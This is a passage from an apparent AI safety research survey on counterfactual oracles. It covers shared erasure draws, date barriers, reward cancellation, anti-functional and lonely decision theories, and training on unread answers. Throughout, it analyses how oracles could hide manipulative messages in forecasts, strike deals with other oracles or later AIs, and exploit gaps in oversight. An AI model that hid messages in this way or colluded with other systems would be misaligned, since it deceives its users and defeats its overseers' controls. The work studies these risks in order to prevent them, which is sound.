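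The shared draw has to work nearly every time. Let r be the probability that O₂'s answer is hidden, given that O₁'s is. With the same illustrative scores, the deal between the two oracles pays when

(1 − r) × 0.200 > r × 0.001

which means r is below about 99.5%. If people got hold of O₂'s answer in one erasure out of a hundred, the deal would be worthwhile again.

A theorem in *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) makes the logic of joint erasure precise. Let X be an event, with indicator I_X, and suppose the agent gets a constant reward c whenever X happens and the reward R otherwise. It values a policy π at

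E[(1 − I_X) · R | π] + c · P(X)

An agent that thinks X is impossible values the same policy at

E[(1 − I_X) · R | π] / (1 − P(X))

If the policy can't affect P(X), both agents rank all policies in the same order. Under joint erasure, X is the event that somebody reads at least one oracle's answer, so each oracle behaves as if nobody ever reads any of the answers.

The condition on P(X) is harder to meet for a group of oracles than for one. A laboratory that seals its own random source still can't stop a rival from leaving the scheme after a run of disappointing forecasts. X would then depend partly on the oracles' forecasts.

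A commenter on Armstrong's argument pointed out that a single global draw isn't enough if the oracle is unsure that the draw is global. A modest chance that like-minded oracles exist outside the scheme can make it worthwhile to send a message, just as it can for an oracle that is unsure it is the only one. Showing the oracle the code that reads the shared draw doesn't remove this doubt, because the laboratory still can't show that no other oracle exists.

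It would also need a definition of "oracle". Many existing systems make predictions, and Rubi and Johannes mention the flash crash as a case where automated predictions may have fulfilled themselves. People's predictions can also fulfill themselves without machines, as in an asset bubble. Excluding every predictor isn't feasible, and wherever the scheme draws the line, an oracle could probably influence some of the predictors that don't count as oracles.

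Even a perfect shared draw leaves two routes open. A misaligned AI can still arise unaided within the horizon, and this may be more likely if a safety project loses the help of all its oracles at once. Joint erasure also doesn't cover answers that people read before the present question, so an updateless oracle can still benefit from messages in those answers.

### Asking again after an erasure

Operators who lose an answer will want to ask another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. *Contest*, a call offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, similarly required entrants who wanted to run several oracles on one problem to justify why it would work.

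A shared draw could enforce the rule if it applied to the question instead of the oracle, because every oracle's answer to that question would then be hidden. Operators could still reword the question, so somebody would have to decide when two questions count as the same.

One forum commenter doubted that asking again achieves much. If ε is 1%, operators who may ask a second oracle go without an answer one time in 10,000. A single oracle with ε at 0.01% leaves them without an answer just as often, and they don't turn to a replacement when its answer is hidden, but only a hundredth as many answers get scored.

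cousin_it proposed a pause instead. Whenever an erasure hides an N-day forecast, everybody stops using oracles for N days. Clients receive compensation from "erasure insurance", which should be affordable because erasures are rare.

The pause takes up little time only when forecasts are short. Suppose people ask one question a day and ε is 1%, so an erasure comes after 100 questions on average. The pauses then take up about 2% of all days with two-day forecasts and 78% with one-year forecasts. Lowering ε to 0.01% reduces the 78% to about 3.5%, but scored answers then come about 28 years apart.

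The LessWrong user sandfort suggested a similar rule for a single session, in which operators run several oracles in sequence and stop at the first erasure. With ten oracles and ε at 1%, they receive all ten answers about 90% of the time. The first oracle can't gain from the others' messages, because its erasure ends the session before they answer. But when the tenth is scored, people have already read the other nine answers. sandfort meant this as a way to assemble a long answer from short ones, and conceded that adding erasures to a low-bandwidth oracle doesn't make it safer.

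Suppose an erasure hides the oracle's prediction of what a person will conclude, and that person asks the oracle a different question, a subquestion, during the wait. The oracle might slant its answer to make the conclusion easier to predict. The forum reply was that each answer is scored separately, so the oracle has no reason to do this. That is true of a causal oracle that maximizes its score in one episode, but not of one that takes into account how its policy affects other answers.

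### Shorter forecasts and forbidden dates

Armstrong next suggests using only oracles that look a few minutes ahead. An AI that wanted to reward such an oracle would have to take over the world in an implausibly short time. More generally, he thinks builders can allow longer answers when the horizon is shorter.

To see how much this helps, suppose there is a constant 2% chance per year, an invented figure, that a misaligned AI arises and is willing to reward the oracle. The chance is about one in 2.6 million over ten minutes, 0.01% over two days and 0.5% over three months. With the earlier scores, adding a message becomes worthwhile when the chance reaches about 0.5%, so forecasts of up to three months would be safe from this route. But that threshold exists only because the message slightly reduces accuracy. If it didn't, the oracle would gain by adding the message at any horizon.

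Short horizons don't stop forecasts from influencing each other, because share traders can react to a second oracle within minutes. Short horizons also don't solve the problem of repeated use, since messages in earlier answers may have had years to take effect.

The obvious drawback is that people often want predictions about next year. Rubi and Johannes mention that it may be possible to chain short predictions into a long one. They raise this for an oracle that cares only about a short period, though they are not optimistic that this restriction would make its predictions safe.

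A less drastic rule would allow long forecasts but forbid any from crossing a chosen date. In the earlier example, an AI due on 10 June could arrive on 7 June because each two-day forecast overlapped with the next. If no forecast may span midnight at the start of 10 June, two-day forecasts can't be made on 8 or 9 June. The oracle that answers on 7 June then has no AI to reward it, provided that none arises unaided before 10 June.

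A barrier every New Year's Day would rule out all forecasts longer than a year, and a forecast made in early December could cover no more than about a month.

Date barriers and short horizons both need worldwide coordination, and cousin_it noted that such precautions protect only the past. Today's oracle's incentive to add a message depends on whether people will obey the rule later, when they may be tempted to bend it. In the June example, an unbroken chain gave the 7 June oracle a 9.9% chance of reward. It would therefore add the message if it thought people were more than about 5% likely to ask the forbidden questions anyway.

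### Cancelling the reward

Builders could also guard the oracle with a system that shuts it down, without reward, if a takeover seems imminent. Armstrong sees this as having an advantage over the usual problem of switching off a dangerous AI, because the shutdown system belongs to the confined oracle and its builders design it. The later AI would have to overpower that system quickly from outside.

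He combines this with steep discounting. The oracle predicts a quantity for every day of the coming year. After an erasure, it earns a score each day, but later scores count for much less. No score is final until the end of the year, and a shutdown cancels them all.

Suppose an honest forecast scores 0.8 a day, an AI in control can raise this to 1, and each day counts for 10% less than the day before. The weights add up to about 10, so a year of honest forecasts is worth 8.0. An AI that takes control after 100 days can add only about 0.00005 to that total. Two functional oracles considering a deal to bring about this AI would each risk 8.0 to gain 0.00005, so a one in 150,000 chance of shutdown is enough to make the deal unattractive. Without discounting, the AI could raise the total from 292 to 345, and the chance of shutdown would have to exceed 15% to make the deal unattractive.

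The threat of shutdown is less effective against an AI that arises unaided. Nobody reads the erased answer, so a causal oracle's message doesn't make takeover or shutdown more likely. Discounting is the main deterrent here. The message loses the oracle 0.001 a day, which adds up to about 0.01 before the AI takes control, far more than the AI can make up after day 100. An AI that arrives after 20 days can still make up the loss, and the message is worthwhile if the chance of such an AI is above about 4%.

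Steep discounting puts about 95% of the weight on the first four weeks of a year-long forecast. The oracle then has almost no incentive to be accurate about most of the year, so steep discounting has much of the same drawback as a short horizon.

The scheme also needs positive scores. Under a squared-error penalty, cancelling the total would replace a loss with zero, so the oracle would do better if it were shut down. Armstrong allows for a negative reward on shutdown, which avoids this problem if the reward is negative enough. The daily score also needs an upper limit that the AI can't override. Otherwise the AI could offer a reward large enough to outweigh any discount.

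### Erasure inside a model

Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* hides the answer in a planning world instead of the real one. The system learns rules for how its surroundings change and uses them to project this planning world forward from the present state. People in the projection always see a blank screen. The system looks for the answer that best matches the projected outcome, then shows that answer to its real users. For simplicity, Holtman assumes that every question is about the state of the world two time steps later.

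Users always receive their answers under this scheme, so it is hard to learn what would happen after a blank screen. Holtman notes that Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures solve this problem by providing examples. He also suggests a source of evidence that doesn't require erasing answers: past occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question. Those answers gave them no more information about the present question than a blank screen would have.

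A commenter on *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* proposed something similar. The system would collect data by giving random answers and randomly deciding whether people read them. It would then choose the answer with the best "natural direct effect", meaning the answer's effect on accuracy if the world stayed as it would be after an empty answer. For the company, the system would compare every forecast with a profit of 6, even though people who read the forecast would change the profit. The commenter thought this made the zero rewards and the shutdown after each answer unnecessary.

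Under repeated use, Holtman's oracle leaves out the hidden message because it takes the present state, including the effects of its earlier answers, as the fixed starting point of the projection. Holtman also specifies that none of his designs uses learned knowledge of the system's own decision-making to build the planning world. The protection depends on how this oracle chooses its answers, so a system that chose its policy from the prior would not have it.

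A later AI can still appear in the projection, but it finds no stored answer there because the answer goes only into the scoring formula. To get the answer, it would have to run its own copy of the oracle, which leaves a causal oracle in the same position as when builders seal the record. If the question asks for a text, the later AI can also write that text itself.

One forum proposal would add a hostile-AI detector to an oracle that simulates the world. Builders would install the detector as real hardware, and the oracle would return an error instead of a forecast if the simulated copy were triggered. If only molecular nanotechnology could get past the builders' defences, the oracle could instead return an error whenever nanotechnology appeared in the simulation, but it would also do so when people had developed nanotechnology for ordinary reasons.

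A second oracle causes more trouble. Holtman repeats the warning that answers become harder to interpret if people in the planning world routinely consult another oracle when the first one's screen is blank. If two laboratories both use his design, each oracle's planning world contains the other's published forecast. For the company, both report 10.5. The deal between oracles also becomes slightly more attractive, because the rare double erasures that penalized sending a message no longer occur.

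Builders could try to blank every oracle's screen in the projection. Holtman describes how builders might edit a planning world that lists physical objects in a readable form, for example by adding a barrier that doesn't exist in reality. The same technique could remove other oracles' answers, but only those the builders knew about and could find in the model.

### An algorithm that outputs nothing anywhere

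A commenter on Rubi and Johannes's work suggested that each oracle should predict a world where, as if by a law of nature, nobody can ever read an oracle's answer, so people would have no reason to build a replacement. Another commenter replied that when the first oracle stays silent, people will build one that works, and that ruling this out takes something like a logical counterfactual.

A logical counterfactual asks what would be true if a computation had a different result. In the copy example, a technician who forces one agent to press a different button leaves the other agent's choice unchanged, but a logical counterfactual about their shared algorithm has to change both choices. On this proposal, the oracle assumes that its algorithm outputs nothing wherever anybody runs it, and predicts what would happen then.

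There is no agreed definition of what would be true if a fixed program gave a different result on a fixed input. The actual result is a mathematical fact, so assuming a different one produces a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Somebody has to decide which other facts change and which stay the same.

One defender of the proposal described a detailed simulation in which every attempt to compute the millionth digit of pi gives 7. Mathematics books in the simulation would agree, and their counts of the 7s in longer stretches of pi would be off by one. But it is unclear whether a program that adds up the first two million digits, without ever displaying them, also computes the millionth. The defender admitted that it might be hard to define formally what counts as a computation. Other forum writers reject logical counterfactuals when taken literally.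 One alternative is to say that if the agent had chosen differently, its source code would have been different.

If the idea could be made to work, it would solve the problem of repeated use. The oracle would assume that all its earlier answers were empty too, so no policy of adding messages could have prepared the world for the present question. It would also stop two oracles with the same algorithm from making a deal, because each would assume that both are silent.

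Oracles with different algorithms are harder to deal with. The proposal's author argued by induction that when O₁ assumes it is silent, O₂ is alone and behaves like a safe single oracle, and that the same reasoning extends to any number of oracles. For the company, the lone O₂ reports 6, people read that, and O₁ predicts 7.8. A third oracle with another algorithm would raise this to 8.88. The forecasts still rise with the number of oracles, but they no longer keep raising each other towards 10.5.

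A critic objected that O₂ might lack the information that O₁ is silent. If O₂ still models O₁ as giving its usual forecast, the loop returns. The author answered that O₁ should search its simulation for every process with the same logical structure as itself, including those O₂ uses to predict it, and delete their outputs. This fix relies on the same undefined notion of a shared computation.

The schemes give these forecasts for the company, with ε at 1% where there is a draw:

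| Scheme | Two oracles, same algorithm | Two oracles, different algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Separate draws | 10.39 | 10.39 |
| One shared draw | 6 | 6 |
| Blank screen in each planning world | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Own algorithm outputs nothing anywhere | 6 | 7.8 |

An AI that arises without the oracle's help remains a problem, because it exists in the imagined world whether or not the oracle is silent. It can't reward a particular answer there, because every copy of the oracle it runs outputs nothing. But it could write a harmful text or choose a price whose digits carry a message, and the oracle would honestly predict either one.

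Rubi and Johannes describe an oracle that predicts what would happen if a much simpler oracle with fixed outputs took its place. This needs no logical counterfactual and keeps the imagined world close to the real one, but the forecast depends on what the substitute reports. If the substitute reports 6 for the company, the oracle predicts 7.8, and if it reports 10, the oracle predicts 10.2. They warn that the substitute would pose a risk if the oracle could influence how the substitute was built.

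People may also infer something from an empty answer. When erasures are random, users know that some answers disappear. But if real screens are never blank, people in the model who see a blank screen might work out that they are in a prediction and behave differently. The commenter who raised this suggested replacing the empty answer with a specified action by the operators. The operators could then ask for the predicted result of each action on a list and carry out the best one. But the commenter observed that the oracle and its operators would then together form a system that maximises expected utility, and that the operators might eventually let the oracle write the list.

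## Can the oracle be given a decision rule that refuses such deals?

The erasure schemes change the environment in which the oracle earns its reward. Armstrong also looked for a decision rule that would keep the oracle honest even with separate draws and with other oracles outside its builders' control.

In his model of two oracles, neither a causal nor a functional decision rule is enough to make O₁ refuse such deals. A causal O₁ gives in to an O₂ that is bound to add a message, and a functional O₁ cooperates without being pressured.

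*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes a version of functional decision theory that refuses extortion. The agent starts with the choice that causal decision theory recommends, then looks for processes elsewhere that probably compute the same thing as its own decision. It acts on such a link if doing so would benefit it, but returns to the causal choice if someone uses the link to extort it. An oracle with this rule would still add a message if it thought a link with O₂ was likely enough, because the deal benefits both oracles.

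### A rule that assumes its own silence

Armstrong proposes anti-functional decision theory (AFDT). The builders choose a default answer a∅, such as a blank message. The oracle then chooses in two steps.

1. It assumes that its algorithm outputs a∅ wherever anything computes it, including in copies, simulations and equivalent programs, and works out what everyone else would do in response.
2. It holds those responses fixed and chooses its own answer causally.

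In simplified notation, the three rules choose the answer a that maximises these quantities:

causal: E[R | do_C(answer = a)]

functional: E[R | do_F(algorithm = a)]

AFDT: E[R | do_F(algorithm = a∅), do_C(answer = a)]

R is the reward. The operator do_C sets the oracle's own answer and changes what that answer physically affects. The operator do_F sets the output of the oracle's algorithm and changes everything that depends on that output, such as another system's prediction of the oracle.

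In *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek says that causal decision theory has an agent suppose that she chooses an action, while functional decision theory has her suppose that her decision algorithm outputs it. AFDT has the oracle suppose both at once, but about different answers, so it supposes that it gives one answer while its algorithm outputs another. Taken literally, this can't be true of a working oracle. The oracle treats its own answer like the button press in the copy example, where the technician forced the agent to press a button and the copy's move stayed the same.

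If nobody else computes the oracle's algorithm, the first step changes nothing and AFDT gives the causal answer. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) makes the corresponding point about functional theory, which behaves just like causal theory when only the agent's action depends on her decision function. AFDT therefore does not change the honest answer of a single, isolated oracle.

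With two oracles, suppose O₁ follows AFDT and O₂ is functional. O₁ first assumes that it outputs a blank message. No reader of a blank message builds an AI, so O₂ would score 0.800 by being honest and 0.799 by adding a message, and it chooses honesty. O₁ then takes O₂'s honesty as given, faces the same two scores, and is honest too, so the result is (x, x). If both oracles follow AFDT, each assumes that the other has a reason to be honest, and the result is again (x, x).

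One reader of the proposal asked why O₂ should know that O₁'s answer is blank just because O₁ assumes it. The assumption works if O₂ predicts O₁ by running O₁'s algorithm, because do_F changes the result of that run as well. It may not work if O₂ relies on something else, such as a rumour that O₁'s laboratory has been careless. O₂ might then still expect a message from O₁ and add its own, and O₁'s causal step would lead O₁ to add one too.

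The builders also have to choose the default well, because the table of scores is a coordination problem with two stable outcomes, and the default determines which one the oracles reach. If the default were y, O₂ would reply with y, and so would O₁. Armstrong mentions a variant with no default, in which the oracle works out the functional solution and then chooses its best reply to it. This oracle would still add the message, because y is the best reply to y. Armstrong finds the variant interesting for other purposes, since an oracle using it can knowingly reach a deal only when neither side would gain by backing out alone.

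AFDT doesn't make low-bandwidth oracles safe if they answer in turn, because even causal oracles may combine their answers into a dangerous message. If the oracles answer simultaneously, Armstrong considers causal and AFDT oracles safe and functional ones dangerous. His conclusion about causal oracles assumes that each starts out trusting the other not to give half of a dangerous message. If one expected the other to do so, its best reply would be to give the other half.

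### Offers that look like facts

AFDT depends on O₂ responding to the imagined blank message. If O₂ adds a message whatever O₁ does, O₁ compares 0.998 with 0.008 in its causal step and adds one too. O₂ therefore gains by pretending that its answer is inevitable. Armstrong compares this to a kidnapper who says the hostages will die unless somebody pays, or a government that says it never negotiates.

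To see through the pretence, O₁ has to notice that O₂ gains nothing from a message if O₁'s answer is blank. An opponent could make this harder to notice by building O₂ as a simple program that can only output y. O₁ would then have to work out what the builder, which Armstrong calls an ancestor, would have built if it had expected O₁'s answer to be blank. The ancestor would have had no reason to build such a program, so O₁ should treat O₂ as honest.

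Armstrong thinks this is simpler than what a functional agent has to do, which is to tell extortion from trade so that it can refuse the first and accept the second. An AFDT oracle acts as if neither were happening. It still has to detect them, and it has little room for error. Because the last step of AFDT is causal, O₁ has the same threshold as a causal oracle. If messages always work, O₁ adds its own message once it assigns more than about a 0.1% chance to O₂ being committed to a message for non-strategic reasons.

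Some opponents really are fixed. A laboratory that trains O₂ badly may produce an oracle that always adds the message, even though nobody wanted to influence O₁. No ancestor would have planned differently, so under AFDT as defined, O₁ should comply.

A later AI raises a similar difficulty. If the AI would reward O₁ only to influence it, then it has no reason to do so under the assumption that O₁'s answer is blank, and O₁ expects no reward. But the AI might have adopted a general policy of rewarding oracles that add messages, because most oracles are ordinary causal ones. That policy would exist whether or not O₁'s algorithm outputs a blank. If the AI could read the scorer's record, O₁ would add the message once the chance of such an AI exceeded about 0.5%. The AI would also have little reason to exclude AFDT oracles from its policy, since a general offer does influence them.

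AFDT does better against an AI that can't read the record and has to run a copy of the oracle. O₁ assumes that the copy outputs a blank, which gives the AI no number to match. The rule also works for repeated questions. A functional oracle had a reason to include a message because it assumed that its algorithm had already put messages in the 499 earlier answers. An AFDT oracle assumes that those runs gave blank answers. Its present answer can't change the past, so a message would only lower its score.

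### What the rule costs

An AFDT oracle acts on false assumptions about other agents. Let r₁(x) be O₁'s best reply when O₂ outputs x, and let r₂(x) be O₂'s best reply when O₁ outputs x. O₁ assumes that O₂ outputs r₂(a∅), so it answers r₁(r₂(a∅)). If O₂ can follow this reasoning, it will instead reply to O₁'s actual answer and output r₂(r₁(r₂(a∅))).

The error does no harm in the deal between the oracles, because O₂ is honest in both cases. It can do harm in matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails. O₁ wins if the coins match, and otherwise O₂ wins. Suppose O₁'s default is heads. It assumes O₂ will reply with tails, so it shows tails itself. O₂ foresees this and shows heads. O₁ loses every round, although it could have won half of them by choosing at random.

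The same error makes ordinary forecasts worse. One example is the company that makes 6 if nobody reads a forecast, when O₂ is a causal oracle that correctly models O₁'s rule.

| | O₁'s picture | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| O₁'s forecast, as O₂ expects it | blank | 7.78 |
| O₂'s forecast | 6 | 8.84 |
| Expected profit after an erasure of O₁'s answer | 7.78 | 9.47 |

These figures assume separate draws, with ε at 1% for both oracles. O₁'s forecast is about 1.69 too low even in the episodes that earn it reward. Armstrong describes such errors as the downside of refusing every offer and forcing others to adjust.

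He also grants that AFDT is a bad decision theory for an aligned agent. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor offers an agent an opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box. An AFDT agent assumes that the predictor foresaw her default, so she takes both boxes, which adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. If her default is to take one box, she expects $1,001,000 and gets $1,000. She also defects against a copy of herself in the prisoner's dilemma, whatever her default is.

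She can't easily learn from this. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* argues that a causal agent can't come to believe that someone reliably predicts her own choices, however often she sees the predictions succeed, though she can believe this about predictors of other people. It cites a case by Oesterheld and Conitzer in which this leads a causal agent to take a bet that loses money on average. AFDT has the same problem because it always treats the agent's answer as separate from the answer others predict.

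An agent who understood these losses would want to stop following AFDT. If she could switch to a rule that takes one box before the predictor examined her, she would win $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. Armstrong concludes that an AFDT agent will try to design a successor that follows another rule, and that builders will always need to check that optimisation hasn't removed AFDT from the oracle. An oracle that cares only about one episode has less to gain from a successor than an agent with lasting goals. But the builders might remove the rule themselves by training the oracle to forecast better.

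AFDT also inherits functional decision theory's open problem of finding out which parts of the world depend on an algorithm. MacDermott and colleagues see no method for this yet, even in principle. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* suggests practical tests, such as comparing source code or searching for inputs on which two programs disagree. In that paper's setting, an agent who misses a link makes the choice causal decision theory recommends and only loses a chance to profit. But an AFDT oracle that misses a link may mistake a bargaining position for a fixed fact and accept the deal the rule was meant to block.

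### An oracle that does not know which copy it is

So far O₁ has known that it is O₁. Now suppose the same program runs as both O₁ and O₂, and each receives exactly the same input. Neither can tell which one it is, so it gives each possibility a probability of one half. If the oracle asks which policy would be best for all its copies, it gets

always honest: 0.5 × 0.800 + 0.5 × 0.800 = 0.800

always add the message: 0.5 × 0.998 + 0.5 × 0.998 = 0.998

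It adds the message. Armstrong warns that an agent who doesn't know her position can reason this way even if her decision theory is causal. In his earlier work on anthropic decision theory, which deals with agents unsure which copy they are, he calls beliefs about how one's decision relates to other agents' decisions "self-confirming linkings" when believing them makes them true. If both copies believe that they will decide alike, both choose the message, which makes the belief true.

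A stricter causal oracle would change only the answer it is writing and treat the other as fixed. If it cares about its own score and expects the other copy to be honest, it still compares 0.800 with 0.799 and leaves the message out. But uncertainty about its position can mislead even this oracle if its reward refers to a particular oracle instead of whichever one is choosing.

Suppose both copies want to maximise O₁'s score, and that people who read O₂'s message build an AI that rewards O₁ whatever O₁ said. If the oracle is O₁, adding a message costs 0.001. If it is O₂, adding one raises O₁'s score from 0.800 to 0.998. The expected gain is

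0.5 × 0.198 − 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0985

The oracle adds the message only for its physical effects, and it would do so as long as it thought it had more than about a 0.5% chance of being O₂.

The same reasoning applies when one of the positions is inside a simulation. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues that a causal agent in Newcomb's problem may be a simulation that the predictor is running to make its prediction. If she gives this a probability of one half and cares about the real agent's money, she takes one box, because that gains $1,000,000 half the time and loses $1,000 the other half. The post argues that she should also pay in a counterfactual mugging, for a similar reason.

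That weakens a premise of the earlier argument about later AIs, which was that an AI would reward an oracle only if it reasoned updatelessly. A causal AI might also reward the oracle if it suspected that it was inside the oracle's forecast, where its decision could lead the real oracle to add the message.

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) look for reasonable beliefs about one's own position under which causal decision theory recommends the policy that looks best in advance. Some of their approaches model the world as running simulations of the agent, and another uses no simulations. For each approach they prove that, under certain conditions, the policies causal decision theory allows include the one that is best according to the prior. An oracle's causal decision rule may therefore offer little protection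 if the builders leave open how it forms beliefs about where it is.

### Fixing the position in advance

AFDT has the same weakness, because its last step is causal. If the oracle doesn't know which copy it is, choosing "its own" answer can mean choosing every copy's answer, which undoes the assumption that the others output a blank. Armstrong therefore requires the builders to tell the oracle, before it considers any policy or action, that it is the one in a certain box, at a certain time, answering a certain question. The oracle should behave as if this were true even if it is false.

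The requirement limits how updateless the oracle can be. In the card draw, an agent who took it as settled that she held the payer's card would no longer count what her policy earns in the other position, so she would refuse to pay.

Armstrong considers an updateless version of his rule, AUDT, and concludes that the name would be misleading because the oracle would have to start out updated on its own position. The oracle could still choose in advance how to respond to other information, but it couldn't trade a loss as O₁ for a gain as O₂, or a loss on question 500 for a gain on question 3.

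The instruction to "behave as if" is meant to cover cases where the oracle is mistaken about where it is. A copy running elsewhere should also answer as if it were the oracle in the box, whether or not it can find out where it really is. This works only for an oracle that follows instructions about how to reason.

### A simulator that copies the instructions

A commenter questioned whether builders can specify a position at all. If the oracle is a neural network trained on examples, a distant superintelligence simulating the oracle's surroundings could have produced its present input and all its training data. The oracle receives nothing that distinguishes the box its builders have in mind from similar boxes in those simulations.

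Such a simulator could score a manipulative answer as perfect in its own simulation, in the hope that the real oracle would then give that answer to real people. Suppose the oracle thinks there is a chance s that it is in a simulation that scores every answer, giving 1.000 with the message and 0.800 without it. In the real world, the builders score only 1% of answers, and the message costs 0.001. The message is worth including when

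s × 0.200 > (1 − s) × 0.01 × 0.001

which requires s to be above only about one in 20,000. Earlier, the erasure probability cancelled out of the comparison. Here it doesn't, because the builders hide answers rarely and the simulator can score all of them. Making erasures rarer would lower the threshold further. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has shown that a trained oracle would entertain such a possibility.

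Armstrong replied that the builders could describe two kinds of world that fit the oracle's observations: a universe of galaxies and particles, and a simulation inside another AI. They could then have the oracle give the second kind a prior probability of zero, which no later evidence could raise. He granted that this would fail against a superintelligence able to simulate the whole reachable universe, but thought it would work against most others.

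The commenter answered that the reply assumes builders can design the oracle, or the process that produces it, to have such a prior. Ordinary training offers no obvious way to do this. Writing "you are not in a simulation" in the question wouldn't be enough, because a simulator can put the same sentence in its own inputs and still give the best score to whatever answer it wants. Armstrong's instruction about position has the same problem.

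The answer seems right for an oracle that gets its beliefs from training data and its instructions from text. Armstrong's reply would be stronger for an oracle whose builders can read and edit its world model, but it would then depend on their ability to edit the model, not on AFDT.

### Blind to every consequence

Rubi and Johannes describe a more demanding ideal, a "consequence-blind" oracle, which ignores every connection between its prediction and its model of the world. AFDT still allows the oracle to count the physical effects of its answer and relies on erasures to make them harmless. A consequence-blind oracle ignores those effects too. Since every influence is either causal or acausal, an oracle that ignores both kinds has no reason to prefer one answer for what it would bring about.

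They describe this as following a "lonely causal decision theory". The oracle ignores acausal influence because the theory is causal, and it ignores its influence on other agents, through whom a prediction must pass to affect the world, because the theory is lonely. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, which first stated the theory, defines it as a change to an agent's causal diagram. Before choosing, the agent cuts the last link in every path from its decision to another agent's decision, treating its own future decisions as another agent's. It replaces each cut link with a fixed prior over its own action, so that in its model other agents behave as they would on average if that prior were correct. The cuts apply only while it is choosing, so it can keep an accurate model of the world for everything else.

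Holtman noted in a comment that counterfactual oracles break the first link in the chain from an answer to people's decisions, while the lonely theory breaks the last one. An erasure actually stops people from reading the answer. People can still read a lonely oracle's answer, but the oracle chooses it as though it couldn't influence them.

An oracle's prior over its own answer strongly affects what it reports. Suppose a lonely oracle forecasts a company's profit, its builders score the answers that people read, and the company makes 4.2 + 0.6o when people read the answer o. The oracle reports 4.2 + 0.6k, where k is the answer its prior leads it to expect of itself, so it reports 7.8 if k is 6 and 10.5 if k is 10.5. If the prior says that its answer will be blank, it reports 6, much as if its answer had been erased. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* doesn't settle how to compute the prior,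 and notes that the prior has no effect in its test problems. Holtman saw the choice of prior as an open setting that builders could use to trade usefulness against suppressing manipulation.

The theory also works only if the oracle's model labels agents correctly. If the oracle models investors as a curve linking forecasts to profits, rather than as people, it has no links to other agents to cut, so it would count its effect on the profit and report the self-fulfilling 10.5. Even with correct labels, the theory can seriously handicap other kinds of AI, since a lonely agent sees no point in asking a person to open a door. An oracle has less need to influence people, but it often has to predict how they will influence each other. The theory leaves the links between people intact, but a variant that cut the links between all agents would remove them.

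A lonely oracle handles some of the cases that defeat AFDT. If O₂ really is fixed on its message, its readers will build an AI, but O₁ assumes that its own answer won't affect how the AI treats it, so it can't expect a reward for adding a message. This again relies on a harmless prior. If O₁ starts out expecting to include the message, it expects the AI to hold the price at the number containing the message, and that number becomes its best forecast. Not knowing whether it is O₁ or O₂ also matters less, because the gain of 0.198 in the earlier example came from people reading the message, and a lonely oracle ignores that effect.

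The distant simulator remains a problem. It can decide in advance that the number containing the message will be correct, so it doesn't have to respond to the oracle's answer. An oracle that takes seriously that it might be simulated would then report that number because it believed the number was correct, even if it ignored the consequences of its answer.

One way to pursue the ideal is to keep the oracle from recognising itself. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* proposes a system whose world model has no concept of "me". Rubi and Johannes prefer an oracle unaware of its own existence to one that knows about its influence and is merely rewarded for ignoring it. But they think this ignorance would be hard to maintain, because an oracle might infer its existence just from the fact that machines can make predictions.

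Rubi and Johannes also point out that such an oracle can still produce self-fulfilling answers. Its model of the world may include the machine it runs on, as one more forecaster whose answers people read. To predict the company's profit, it would have to predict that machine's forecast, which depends on another prediction of the same kind, and so on until the oracle settles on 10.5. They think this may be safer than an oracle that picks whichever self-fulfilling answer scores best, but they don't know which answer it would settle on when several are self-fulfilling.

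## Would training on unread answers produce an oracle that reasons this way?

AFDT and the lonely theory both assume that somebody can write a decision rule into the oracle. Builders who train a neural network instead choose the examples, the score and the training algorithm, and how the network produces its answers depends on whatever method results from that training.

### The design as a training procedure

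Dai's machine-learning version of the counterfactual oracle uses supervised learning, in which an algorithm compares each answer with a label (the correct value) and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error. As in the safety derivation, the answer must not affect the label. Learning continues while the oracle is in use so that it can adjust when the world changes. After the oracle has answered, a random draw selects which episodes to train on, and an erasure is the selection of an episode for training.

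Christiano had already described this procedure as "counterfactual oversight", for a system that predicts what a person would have told it to do. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* first considers the usual practice of collecting labelled examples, training a system on them and then deploying it. The world may change so that the examples no longer represent it, and the examples may contain accidental patterns that don't hold in use. Christiano proposes labelling a small random sample of the questions the system receives in use, chosen only after it has answered them.

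If the oracle can't predict the draw, then for any question x and answer o,

P(x, o | E) = P(x, o)

Each kind of answer is therefore as common among the scored answers as among all answers. This rules out an oracle that is honest when scored and manipulative when read. Training on historical data does not rule it out, because a capable network might recognise old questions. Christiano thinks the full procedure is more than is needed in most cases, and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random source to choose their examples. He values it as evidence that a robust solution exists and requires fairly few resources.

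The guarantee concerns how often the oracle gives each kind of answer, so people may still read a rare bad answer before one is scored. Suppose an oracle gives a dangerous answer to one question in 10,000. With ε at 1%, a dangerous answer is scored about once in a million questions, and people read an average of 99 dangerous answers before that happens. The score also has to be low enough to mark the answer as bad. A hidden message that lowers the score by 0.001 is as common in scored episodes as in read ones, but it looks like part of a good forecast in both. Dai adds that after the world changes, the oracle might perform very badly, possibly in a malign way, while it adjusts.

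### Zero reward or no update

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula, an answer that people read earns zero. A training algorithm can either learn from that zero or skip the episode. This choice can matter while an oracle is still learning, but as long as ε is fixed, it doesn't change which answer is best for an oracle that already maximises its expected reward.

Suppose a simple learner forecasts many shares like the one in the earlier example, where an honest forecast scores −25 on average in an erasure under the squared-error penalty. The learner tracks the average reward for each forecasting method it has tried. A method it has used 20 times has an 82% chance of never having been scored, which leaves its average at zero, the best possible. The honest method looks worse than an unscored one as soon as it gets its first score. With enough data, the averages settle at −0.25 for honest forecasts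 and lower for the others, but this is slow because erasures are rare. A learner that skips read episodes would have no record of a method that had never been scored.

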